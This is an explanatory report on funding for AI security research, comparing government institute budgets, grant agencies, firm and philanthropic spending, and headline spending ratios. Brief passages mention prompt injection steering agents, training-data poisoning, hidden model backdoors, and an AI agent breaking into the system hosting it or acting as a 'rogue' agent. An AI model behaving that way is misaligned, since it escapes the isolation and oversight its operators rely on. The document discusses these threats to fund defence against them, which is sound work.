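# Who funds AI security research: governments, firms, sovereignty and joint projects

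## What AI security research is and why it needs several funders

AI security research studies how to protect artificial intelligence systems from attack, theft and misuse, and how to protect people from harm done with or by those systems. It ranges from hardening the computers that hold a model to measuring how useful the model is to a hacker. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies build.

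A government with a limited budget for AI security research must choose between paying researchers at home, buying the work from firms, and joining a project with other governments and funders. Which option makes sense depends a good deal on what needs protecting and on whether someone else would have paid for the work anyway.

### What needs protecting

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda from the security company Irregular, the think tank RAND and others, puts the research investment behind such weights in the billions of dollars. An attacker can also slip false examples into the training data to change how the finished model behaves. Agents, models that carry out tasks through software tools with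 little supervision, can pick up hostile instructions from a web page or an e-mail (prompt injection). Attackers can also misuse a working model against someone else, for example to find security flaws in a hospital's software.

AI security research is closely related to AI safety research. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates the two fields by intent. Safety research deals with unintended harm, such as when a user relies on wrong medical advice that a language model gave because of limits in its training data. Security research deals with an opponent, such as an attacker who uses prompt injection to get a model past its filters and make it write malicious code. The two fields also use different tools. A checksum, a short number computed from a message, reveals that noise on the line has garbled the text, but an opponent can alter the message and compute a fresh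 checksum. Preventing this requires a code that depends on a secret key.

Ordinary cybersecurity also involves opponents, but the systems they attack need not involve AI. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which locked computers in Britain's National Health Service, is a typical case.

Intent is a less useful test for separating security from safety when AI agents are involved. An agent that breaks into the system hosting it may have no human attacker behind it, yet the defences against it (isolation, narrow permissions, monitoring) come from security engineering. Gekker and colleagues count such cases as AI security, though they would fit better under safety in the definitions of Lin and colleagues.

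The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, treats malicious use as part of safety, so a budget line headed "AI safety" may well fund security research, while one headed "AI security" may fund national security strategy instead. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper that draws on a consultation with researchers and funders in ten countries, describes AI safety, AI security and cybersecurity as communities that set their priorities separately. Misuse concerns all three, but work that spans them seldom has its own budget line. The Forum has an interest in describing the problem this way because it is recruiting members for a coalition to fix it, but its respondents' complaints about ill-fitting grant calls are specific enough to take seriously.

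### Who pays, and for what

Five kinds of funder support the field. The examples below come from the Paris Peace Forum's survey of funders, except the one for firms, which comes from Gekker and colleagues.

| Payer | What it usually buys | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Government AI institute | Tests of frontier models by its own staff, and in some countries outside grants | The UK's AI Security Institute tests models and runs grant schemes, several of them open to foreign researchers |
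| Public grant agency | University projects over several years, after peer review | Canada's research council and its signals-intelligence agency jointly fund unclassified, publishable work on secure AI |
| AI firm | Protection and testing of its own models, by staff or contractors | Frontier developers use Irregular to attack and assess their systems |
| Philanthropy | Fellowships, academic grants and new organisations, often before governments take an interest | Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, backed AI safety research years before the first government institute opened |
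| Pooled fund | Grants from several backers' money through one selection process | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started the AI Safety Fund together with philanthropic backers |

A government institute does not necessarily give grants. The American and Japanese institutes evaluate models but fund no outside research, and Germany's new institute has funded none so far. A country can therefore have a well-known institute but no grants for its universities, whatever the size of its national budget.

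Relying on a single funder also has risks. According to the Paris Peace Forum, AI safety and security research grew after 2016 largely because one foundation committed to it, and that foundation's strategic preferences shaped fellowships, university grants and new organisations at the same time. Another research fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. When FTX collapsed in 2022, the fund collapsed too, and no other source was ready to take over the projects.

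### Why firms leave some of it undone

A firm will pay for a research project when its own gain exceeds the cost. Society gains whenever the total benefit, including the benefit to rivals, customers and everyone else, exceeds the cost. Some projects are therefore worth funding for society but not for any single firm. Suppose a new defence against prompt injection costs $10 million to develop, saves the developer $4 million, and saves four rivals $4 million each once they copy it. The total benefit is $20 million, but no single firm will pay for the work. Where a firm's own gain already exceeds the cost, a public grant mostly replaces money the firm would have spent.

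Research findings are unusually easy to copy, which is why *s* can be large. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal and economic analysis of frontier AI, lists this spillover near the top of the industry's distortions, noting that safety research has high upfront fixed costs and that much of the benefit goes to others.

Part of *s* is harm that the firm does not pay for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images, which harm their victims psychologically and socially. Incentives weaken further when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source. Liability law could in principle make the developer pay, but only if a court can trace the harm to the developer and the developer has enough money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines a claim of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers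 could cover for one company, and concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly pay it, while many start-ups, on their 2025 finances, plausibly could not.

Defence against foreign states is the clearest case for having several funders. Using RAND's scale of security levels, Gekker and colleagues estimate that a frontier developer can reach SL-3, enough against moderately sophisticated attackers, in about a year with private money, and SL-4, enough against highly sophisticated ones, in two to three years. SL-5, which has to hold against a state with a billion-dollar budget, takes at least five years and active help from national security agencies. Each level costs much more than the one before, while much of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. Firms also cannot buy some of the protection they need, the main example being counterintelligence support.

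These timings are expert judgement. Three of the authors also work at Irregular, which sells the kind of testing and auditing that the agenda recommends. They disclose this, and RAND had the paper independently reviewed. The affiliation is a reason for some caution about the timings, but the point about counterintelligence does not depend on them.

It is hard to say how much research goes undone for these reasons. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic theory and evidence from other fields.

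### What firms will pay for themselves

Firms, however, have strong reasons to protect their own models. If a firm loses weights that cost billions, it bears much of the commercial loss itself. Customers also give firms a reason to invest in safety, as *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows in a formal model. Companies that build products on a provider's model bear costs when it proves unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, and the provider invests in safety to charge the higher fee. Competition among those companies generally raises the investment.

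In the model, audits and fines increase safety investment without public funds, but they reduce the profits from using AI and might slow its adoption. Subsidies increase both investment and profits, but the state has to fund them. The analysis assumes that the companies buying access are all alike. More importantly, the mechanism works only for harm that causes a paying customer some loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* is consistent with this limit. It raises concerns about catastrophes but finds far less evidence of distorted incentives for product accidents and for frequent, minor accidents.

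Both arguments hold, but for different work, and which one applies depends more on who the attacker and victim are than on the technical subject. Firms are responsible for protecting weights from criminals and industrial spies and for fixing flaws that their customers notice. Protecting the same weights from a foreign intelligence service is a reasonable candidate for shared funding. Research on misuse against third parties has a stronger claim on public money, because the people it protects are not the firm's customers. General methods that every developer could adopt, including tests that make results comparable, should also be publicly funded. But a government that funds them alone faces the firm's problem on a larger scale, because it pays for work that benefits every other country.

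The *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists about priorities in AI reliability and security research. Respondents classed an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvement, a sum that would be a modest grant programme for most rich states. The survey also calls for government to put larger sums into areas that scored high on importance but low on tractability, including supply chain security and access control. Access control looks like a doubtful case for public money because developers need it to guard their own weights. A government that pays for it should first establish what it would get beyond the controls developers would install anyway.

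### Three meanings of sovereignty

Joining others looks attractive if every country benefits from shared methods, but sovereignty is often an obstacle. Sovereignty here means a state's ability to decide, act and obtain knowledge about AI without depending on another state or a foreign firm. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a literature review, observes that several governance projects use the term, and that this can hide their different purposes. Three uses of the term matter for research funding.

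AI sovereignty most often means control of infrastructure. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, which presents domestic investment in infrastructure as the only way to keep the country competitive and independent. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides control into data, compute, models and norms, and warns that attempts to close them off could undermine the innovation and interoperability that make AI systems viable. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. A government may host security research in a national data centre, but it does not learn what a foreign model can do just by owning the centre.

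One kind of sovereignty is independent knowledge of risks. The Paris Peace Forum points out that most governments face threats from technology developed abroad and rely on the developers' goodwill to understand them. A country without a frontier model can still have this kind of sovereignty if its experts can test other people's models. Working with allies may add to it.

Sovereignty can also mean the right to decide who takes part in research, by nationality and security clearance, and who sees the results. A US executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of frontier models' cyber capabilities at the National Security Agency, which shares findings only as it sees fit. Such legal restrictions can block a joint project even when all the partners would learn more from it. A government that turns down such a project to protect its sovereignty may keep control over participation but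 give up some independent knowledge.

### The institutes' new names

The names and remits of the two best-known government institutes changed in 2025. On 14 February the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, emphasises chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announces a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office. The institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, nevertheless said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. The institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, says its mission is to equip "governments", in the plural, with a scientific understanding of the risks.

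The United States went further in June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs CAISI to negotiate voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and check foreign systems for hidden backdoors. In March 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), listed five focus areas for the centre, including secure deployment, the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, and competition with China.

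The agency's name has since changed again. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports the presidential directive on terminology, and NIST's page for the agency is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with almost the same list of tasks. Both the old and new lists include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign government that runs a joint project with the centre may therefore find the centre arguing against that government's AI rules elsewhere.

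## How government money is distributed between countries

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has several times the yearly budget of its American, Canadian and Australian counterparts. The American centre has the second-largest budget in cash terms but the smallest as a share of government spending. These rankings cover only the institutes. Research agencies and intelligence services also fund AI security research, but their spending is much harder to isolate.

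### Making the sums comparable

Governments announce AI money in totals that mix purposes, periods and degrees of commitment. Before converting currencies to compare two countries, one has to establish what each sum buys, what period it covers, whether it has actually been provided, and whether it pays the state's own staff or outside researchers.

Misreading the period that a funding figure covers can lead to large errors. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 overview by the Brussels think tank CFG, includes a table that lists £100 million for the UK institute, with "funding secured until 2030". The accompanying text describes an initial investment of over £100 million plus a commitment to keep yearly funding at its 2024/25 level until 2030. Treating the £100 million as a six-year total would understate the funding, at about £17 million a year.

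How firmly money is committed matters most in the United States, where funding passes through several stages. The president sends Congress a request. Congress may pass an authorisation, which permits spending up to a certain sum, but it provides the money through an appropriation. The agency then enters into obligations, which are legal commitments to pay salaries, contractors or grant holders. Of these stages, obligations are the closest to actual spending.

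Appropriations and obligations can differ a good deal in a single year, as at NIST, the parent agency of the American centre (CAISI). According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, Congress appropriated $51.0 million for the agency's AI work in 2025, but NIST obligated only $38.2 million. For 2026, NIST expected to obligate $70.0 million against an appropriation of $56.0 million, exceeding it by roughly the amount left over from 2025. Obligations would therefore rise by 83% between the two years, while the appropriation rose by 10%.

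### The United Kingdom

The UK government committed £240 million to AISI in 2025, which would average £80 million a year over three years or £60 million over four. The institute's reported yearly budget of £66 million covers its own testing and research as well as grants to outsiders.

The Budget of 28 October 2026 added £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days earlier, assigns the money to testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say how long the money must last, although it spread a smaller grant to the AI Economics Institute over three years. If the £120 million is on top of the existing budget, AISI will have about £186 million if it spends it all in one year, £106 million a year if it spreads it over three years, or £96 million a year over four. Other governments should not use £120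 million as an annual benchmark until the Treasury gives the period.

Headline totals for the package are much larger. The trade association techUK, in techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), counts more than £415 million for "AI security initiatives". Four items add up to that sum:

| Item in the October 2026 package | Sum | Is it AI security research? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Yes |
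| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Mostly research that uses AI against biological threats |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Partly: £25m is a challenge fund for British AI and cybersecurity firms |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Mainly an operational service that looks for weaknesses in infrastructure |

The biosecurity money is the hardest to classify. It includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support the laboratory with model credits. Both projects would help against an attacker who used an AI model to design a pathogen, and equally against a natural epidemic. On a strict count, £120 million (29%) of the £415 million is for AI security research. Adding the challenge fund brings the total to £145 million.

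The timing may explain the emphasis on cyber defence. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Budget also gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, whose job of investigating and responding to incidents with rogue AI agents (Professional Security, 2026) is closer to that of an emergency service than to research.

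Sources give different totals for the government's Sovereign AI programme. Professional Security reported that the Budget gave the Sovereign AI Unit an extra £140 million "to back promising UK AI companies". The Treasury's announcement before the Budget came to £120 million, with £60 million for the unit's investment fund and £60 million for a scheme that buys research and development from companies. techUK's breakdown has the same amount for the investment fund but £80 million for the procurement scheme, which accounts for the difference. So less than half of the £140 million is capital for investing in companies. The procurement scheme covers health and care as well as AI security, assurance and safe adoption, and the Treasury has not said how it will divide the money among them. Some of it will buy AI security research, but the whole £80 million should not be counted as funding for that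 research.

### The United States

CAISI's budget is small and has hardly changed. CFG recorded $10 million for its predecessor in 2024/25. For fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to the statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could give CAISI less and still follow Congress's instructions.

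The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal agencies' computer projects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts $5 million of the loan in each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and so puts the centre's resources for 2026 at about $15 million. That is a fair measure of what CAISI could spend in the year, but the loan is a poor guide to lasting support because some of it may have to be repaid from later budgets. Since February 2024 the fund's managers have required new borrowers to repay at least half, and since May 2025 they have favoured full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026).

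For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked for $27 million for CAISI, which is a base of $11 million plus an increase of $16 million. Of the increase, $11 million is for rapid testing of American and foreign systems and $5 million is for research and published evaluations. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a slide deck for NIST's advisory committee, instead shows CAISI rising from $11 million to $28 million. The extra $1 million probably comes from an inflation adjustment, because NIST's AI budget would grow by $17.0 million from the 2026 appropriation but by $16.05 million from a baseline that already includes the adjustment.

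NIST says the increase would fund 34 posts, of which it expects to fill the equivalent of 25 in the first year. The centre would publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029. Without the increase, it would publish four in 2027, rising to five. Dividing the increase by the four additional reports in 2027 gives $4 million per report. That comparison is unfair to the centre because much of its work may never appear in a public report, but a funder should ask what else the increase would produce.

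The same request would expand CAISI but shrink NIST, the agency that houses it, cutting NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. AI is the only programme that would get an increase. Cybersecurity and privacy, the programme closest to AI security research, would lose $4.5 million against its adjusted baseline. The gain for AI security as a whole may therefore be somewhat smaller than the increase in CAISI's own budget.

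Congress has not decided how much funding the centre should get. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though it would not itself provide the money. The annual amount is $7 million less than the president's request. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needed.

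The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration wants. For the agency as a whole, both chambers propose more than the $854 million the administration requested. The House proposes $1.3 billion, according to Gates and Szakal, and the summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives NIST $1.1 billion, with no separate figure for CAISI. Congress had passed none of the regular appropriations bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that a stopgap law funds military construction at largely the 2026 level until 11 December. If the same terms apply to NIST, as is usual with such laws, CAISI still has about $10 million.

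### What an adequate American centre would cost

IFP has tried to answer the question Obernolte left open by costing two versions of CAISI. It based the costs on the staff needed for each task the centre was given by the administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary. The limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and set baseline standards but have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The equipped version, at $84 million, would carry out every task.

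The core of the equipped version costs $52.0 million:

- $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards
- $13.7 million for monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations
- $10.2 million for sharing findings, international standards and work with industry
- $3.5 million for bringing technical experts into government

Support staff, computing, contracts and overheads make up the remaining $32 million.

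The model's estimates depend mainly on staff costs. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, giving about $350,000 per person. It applies this rate to everyone, but acknowledges that it overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior engineers. It assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical staff and adds a 10% buffer for other overheads. It sets contracts and grants at 10% of that base and computing at 8%.

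These percentages imply that the equipped centre would have roughly 180 staff, $7 million for contracts and grants, and less than $6 million for computing. The limited one would have fewer than 60 staff. NIST's own plan for the new posts costs less per person, with a top salary of $169,279 and a salary of $143,913 for most of the scientists and engineers. If NIST could hire the right people at those salaries, IFP's total would be too high, but NIST would have to compete with AI firms for them.

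The estimate for computing looks less secure. IFP points out that evaluators have to try many set-ups to find the most a model can do, and a fixed 8% of staff costs doesn't allow for those trials becoming more expensive as models work for longer on each task. The staffing estimate, however, could be too high, because other agencies may build some of the tests, especially those for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and CAISI would then need fewer people.

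IFP advocates a larger centre and based its estimates partly on conversations with evaluation organisations, which could also benefit from more demand for their work. The $84 million is best treated as the cost of a particular list of tasks, and a government with a shorter list could spend less. IFP's limited version would cost close to the $27 million requested. IFP still considers that request inadequate, partly because officials wrote it before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which IFP considers far more capable of carrying out cyberattacks than earlier models.

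### American research agencies outside the institute

CAISI's budget is a poor measure of all American public spending on AI security research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) also funds university research across the sciences, and the Senate committee proposes $8.8 billion for it in 2027. The committee's summary gives no separate figure for AI security or for AI as a whole. If 1% of the NSF's budget went to AI security, that would be $88 million, more than IFP's equipped version of CAISI would cost.

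Defence and intelligence research raises the same problem. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded work on defending AI systems against deceptive inputs, and its intelligence counterpart, IARPA, has funded work on finding hidden backdoors in models. Both pay outside teams through multi-year projects. IFP says $84 million is about the cost of one medium-sized DARPA project. Spread over four years, a project of that size on AI security would cost $21 million a year, twice CAISI's 2026 appropriation.

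These illustrate scale and are not estimates of what the agencies spend. An estimate would require going through the agencies' awards project by project, deciding which ones count, and dividing each award by its length. Classified work would still be missing, including the model tests that the president ordered at the National Security Agency in June 2026. It is safe to conclude that CAISI is poorly funded for its tasks, but not that the United States spends less on AI security research than Britain does.

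### Other countries and the EU

Canada's 2024 federal budget gave the country's AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, which CFG called modest but stable. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 with A$30 million over four years. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an April 2026 opinion article in Pearls and Irritations, argues for up to A$100 million a year. It says the British institute gets 16 times as much money as the Australian one and has early access to new models as a result. Access may well depend on more than money, however. Some developers told CFG that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, though CFG calls this evidence anecdotal. Money probably helped the institute hire the people who did that work, but a country that doubled its budget could not count on getting earlier access to models.

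The sums for the EU and Singapore are harder to compare. The EU's AI Office started with €46.5 million, which the European Commission moved from existing budgets. The office evaluates models but also enforces the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, so an unknown part of the money pays for regulation. CFG argued in 2024 that the office should not count as a safety institute. The set-up budget also excludes research funded through Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, where AI security projects compete under calls for AI, cybersecurity and civil security.

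Singapore built its institute on the Digital Trust Centre, which received a set-up grant of S$50 million in 2022, before any country had an AI safety institute. The centre's work includes methods for tracing how AI-generated content was produced, and CFG did not know in 2024 how much of the grant remained. An annual figure calculated from the grant would therefore mean little.

For several other countries, the institute's total funding would be hard to work out even from good budget documents. CFG listed funding for Japan's institute and France's evaluation centre as unclear. Japan's institute belongs to a government agency for promoting information technology, and the French centre is a joint project of a national computing institute and a national measurement laboratory, so staff and equipment may appear in the parent bodies' accounts. South Korea placed its institute inside a large state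 electronics laboratory. Germany's institute, which the government approved in June 2026, is too new to have a spending record. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks. Each member has its own budget, so a figure for the association would be a poor measure of Chinese spending on the subject.

Here are the sums that belong to a particular body, with the differences that matter for comparison:

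| Body | Sum | Period | Status | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £240m, reportedly £66m a year | Several years | Government commitment, 2025 | Own testing and research; outside grants |
| UK AISI | £120m extra | Not stated | Budget announcement, October 2026 | Testing, research and technical standards |
| US CAISI | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation | Own testing |
| US CAISI | $10m | Fiscal 2025–26 | Loan | Evaluation tools and tests |
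| US CAISI | $27m | Fiscal 2027 | Request | Mostly own testing; some contracts |
| US CAISI | $20m a year | Fiscal 2027–32 | Authorisation in a bill, not yet law | All the centre's work |
| Canadian institute | C$50m | Five years from 2024 | Federal budget | The institute's programme |
| Australian institute | A$30m | Four years | Government commitment | Monitoring risks and advising government |
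| EU AI Office | €46.5m | Set-up | Moved from existing budgets | Regulation and evaluation |
| Singapore Digital Trust Centre | S$50m | Set-up, 2022 | Grant | Research and testing on digital trust |

### Which bodies pay outside researchers

The ranking of these countries changes when they are compared by the grants available to universities. Britain again ranks high because of AISI's grant schemes and joint programmes such as the Alignment Project. The October package adds money for companies through the cyber challenge fund and the procurement scheme. Canadian researchers may have more grants to apply for than the institute's small budget suggests, because Canada's research council and signals-intelligence agency also fund joint grants.

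CAISI, like the Japanese and German institutes, has not funded outside research, and the US budget request for 2027 would change this only slightly. Of the requested $16 million increase, NIST assigns $0.8 million to grants and similar payments and $3.0 million to research and development contracts. NIST decides what work to contract for, so the contracts would do little to support projects that researchers propose themselves. Salaries and benefits would take $5.1 million, and most of the rest would go to equipment, communications and other services.

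American universities therefore depend on NSF, DARPA and similar agencies for public money in this field. Federal grants may also become a little less useful, because NIST says it will follow new government-wide guidance that bars grant holders from using federal money to publish results unless a law requires publication or an agency has approved it in advance. Researchers can still post papers free of charge, but a foreign partner that wants joint results in a journal should decide early with its collaborators who will pay the fees.

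The Australian institute's announced role is to monitor risks, advise policymakers and regulators, and work with other countries. With A$7.5 million a year, it would have little left for grants after paying a technical team.

### From cash to shares of government spending

Comparing funding for the British, American, Canadian and Australian institutes first requires annual figures. Assuming even spending, Canada's C$50 million over five years is C$10 million a year, and Australia's A$30 million over four years is A$7.5 million a year. For the UK, the reported £66 million is the safest figure because the extra £120 million has no stated period. For the US, the figure is the $10 million appropriation, excluding the loan.

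Rounded exchange rates are accurate enough here, so this section uses US$1.33 to the pound, US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar and US$0.67 to the Australian dollar.

The last step is to divide each yearly sum, in its own currency, by total government spending. Approximate totals are £1.35 trillion for the UK, $7 trillion for the US federal government and C$585 billion for the Canadian federal government. For Australia, Pearls and Irritations gives a federal budget of A$735 billion. The shares are small, so they are easier to state per million. AISI receives about £49 of every £1 million the British government spends.

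| Institute | Yearly sum | In US dollars | Rank in cash | Share per million of government spending | Rank by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £66m | $88m | 1 | 49 | 1 |
| US | $10m | $10m | 2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Canada | C$10m | $7.2m | 3 | 17 | 2 |
| Australia | A$7.5m | $5.0m | 4 | 10 | 3 |

Ranked by share rather than cash, the American centre, CAISI, drops from second place to last, and no plausible correction to its figures changes that. Counting half the loan raises its share to about 2 per million, and using the full 2027 request raises it to about 4. With IFP's $84 million it would reach 12, above Australia but below Canada. Britain's funding is about 17 times Australia's in cash but only about 5 times by share.

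The denominators are not fully comparable, because the British total includes spending by local authorities and the devolved governments, while the other three leave out what states and provinces spend from their own revenue. Including that spending would lower the American, Canadian and Australian shares and increase Britain's lead, but the American centre would still rank last.

IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain puts into its institute, but the round totals above give about $340 million. Getting $850 million from the same American budget requires either an AISI budget of about £164 million a year or a narrower measure of total British spending, such as departmental budgets without pensions and debt interest. Both results support IFP's claim that Britain makes the greater effort, but it is worth checking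 which budget totals IFP used before quoting the $850 million.

Budget shares are useful for deciding what each country should pay into a joint project, since they reflect how much a government can afford. They are a poor guide to what an institute can do, because AI specialists' salaries and computing prices aren't proportionally lower in countries with smaller budgets. At A$100 million a year, the proposed Australian institute would take A$136 of every A$1 million in the federal budget, nearly three times the British share, but would still have less money than AISI.

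Canada's and Australia's budgets are also well below the $26 million that IFP considers the minimum for a useful American centre. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per person, Canada's yearly sum would pay for about 20 people and Australia's for about 14, with nothing left for computing, though these numbers are rough because local salaries may be lower. Institutes this small could become very good at one or two kinds of test, but they could not cover cyber, biological and other risks for every new frontier model, so they would need results from others for the rest.

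## What firms and philanthropies spend, and how large the gap is

AI firms probably spend more on AI security research than governments and philanthropies combined. A middle estimate is about twice as much, but the published figures are so incomplete that the true ratio could be many times higher, or governments and philanthropies could be spending more than firms. Advocates and journalists quote far larger ratios, such as 400 to 1, but those ratios measure something different.

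### What firms disclose

Anthropic gives more detail than most firms about how it divides its resources, but it publishes no budget for AI security research. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that the company did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus for its stock-market listing, and that it told investors the returns on that spending were unclear. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that it did commit $200 million to other research, working with governments on AI's effects on the economy and society. No full security research budget is known for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta either.

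The closest thing to a budget is a measurement of computing power. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic set out figures it wants outsiders to follow and promised that independent evaluators working inside the company would monitor them. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, and the share was 12% for research run by AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of what counted as safety work.

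The 6% probably understates safety's share of the research effort. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic classed computing as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Safety research also tends to need less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of staff is likely to be higher than its share of computing. As a measure of AI security research, the 6% could be too high or too low. Testing whether a model can help a hacker is security research, but most alignment work isn't, and the figure may not include research on protecting weights from theft.

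Other kinds of security spending are more visible but hard to add up. All five companies pay bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws in a firm's systems, but a bounty mostly pays for fixing one product. Security headcounts at Google and Microsoft include people who protect e-mail and cloud services that have little to do with frontier models. Firms tend to announce grants and credits as maximums or multi-year totals, so it is hard to tell how much recipients used in a given year. Some security costs fund no research at all. For example, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The delay may have cost more than a large grant programme.

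Publications offer another way to estimate the share. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort the labs' publications by title into safety, capabilities and other work, then estimated how safety's share changed over time. According to the analysis, Google DeepMind shouldn't be compared directly with OpenAI and Anthropic, because adding a paper to DeepMind's index is a much smaller step than putting a post on the front page of a company website. The method is especially poorly suited to security research, because a firm that finds a new way to steal model weights has good reason not to publish it.

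Audited disclosure would help, depending on what the auditors count. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. The proposal is meant to slow AI development by moving computing power away from capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that this purpose calls for strict definitions, because companies would have an incentive to relabel capability work as safety. They would rather misclassify some safety work as capability work than the reverse. They also treat activities that use little computing power as negligible. Much security research needs skilled people but few chips, so it would barely register in such accounts. A government that wants to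 know what firms spend on security should ask for staff numbers and money as well as computing power.

### What the headline ratios compare

The Paris Peace Forum calculates that for every $400 invested worldwide each year, from all sources, in advancing AI capabilities, philanthropies spend about $1 on AI safety and security research. Their spending comes to about $200 million a year. That $200 million excludes spending by government institutes, public research agencies and firms' own safety and security teams. Adding just AISI's $88 million a year would raise the total by 44%.

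The 1-to-400 ratio doesn't match its own inputs either. Four hundred times $200 million is $80 billion, but the Forum's footnote puts investment in capabilities in the hundreds of billions. At $100 billion the ratio would be 1 to 500, and at $200 billion it would be 1 to 1,000. The Forum argues that how funders allocate money is a bigger problem than the total, and it specifies that the $1 is philanthropic money. Shortening the claim to "one dollar in 400 goes to safety" drops that qualification, and the figures don't support the shortened claim.

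*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), offers a second comparison. It compares about $3.3 billion of federal non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, a ratio of about 1 to 33. The difference in years is a minor problem, but a larger one is that neither figure isolates security spending. The $3.3 billion covers AI research on any subject and excludes defence agencies such as DARPA that fund some of the most relevant work. The $109 billion is mostly not for security either, and CSIS describes private funding as going mainly to late-stage research and commercialisation.

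The figures better support the argument CSIS uses them for, which is that the federal government should fund more AI research in general. A national commission had recommended $16 billion of non-defence funding for 2025, nearly five times the actual amount. CSIS also argues that public and private research complement each other, because firms build on the early-stage work that governments fund. If so, high private spending is no reason for the state to spend less, though the state doesn't have to match it.

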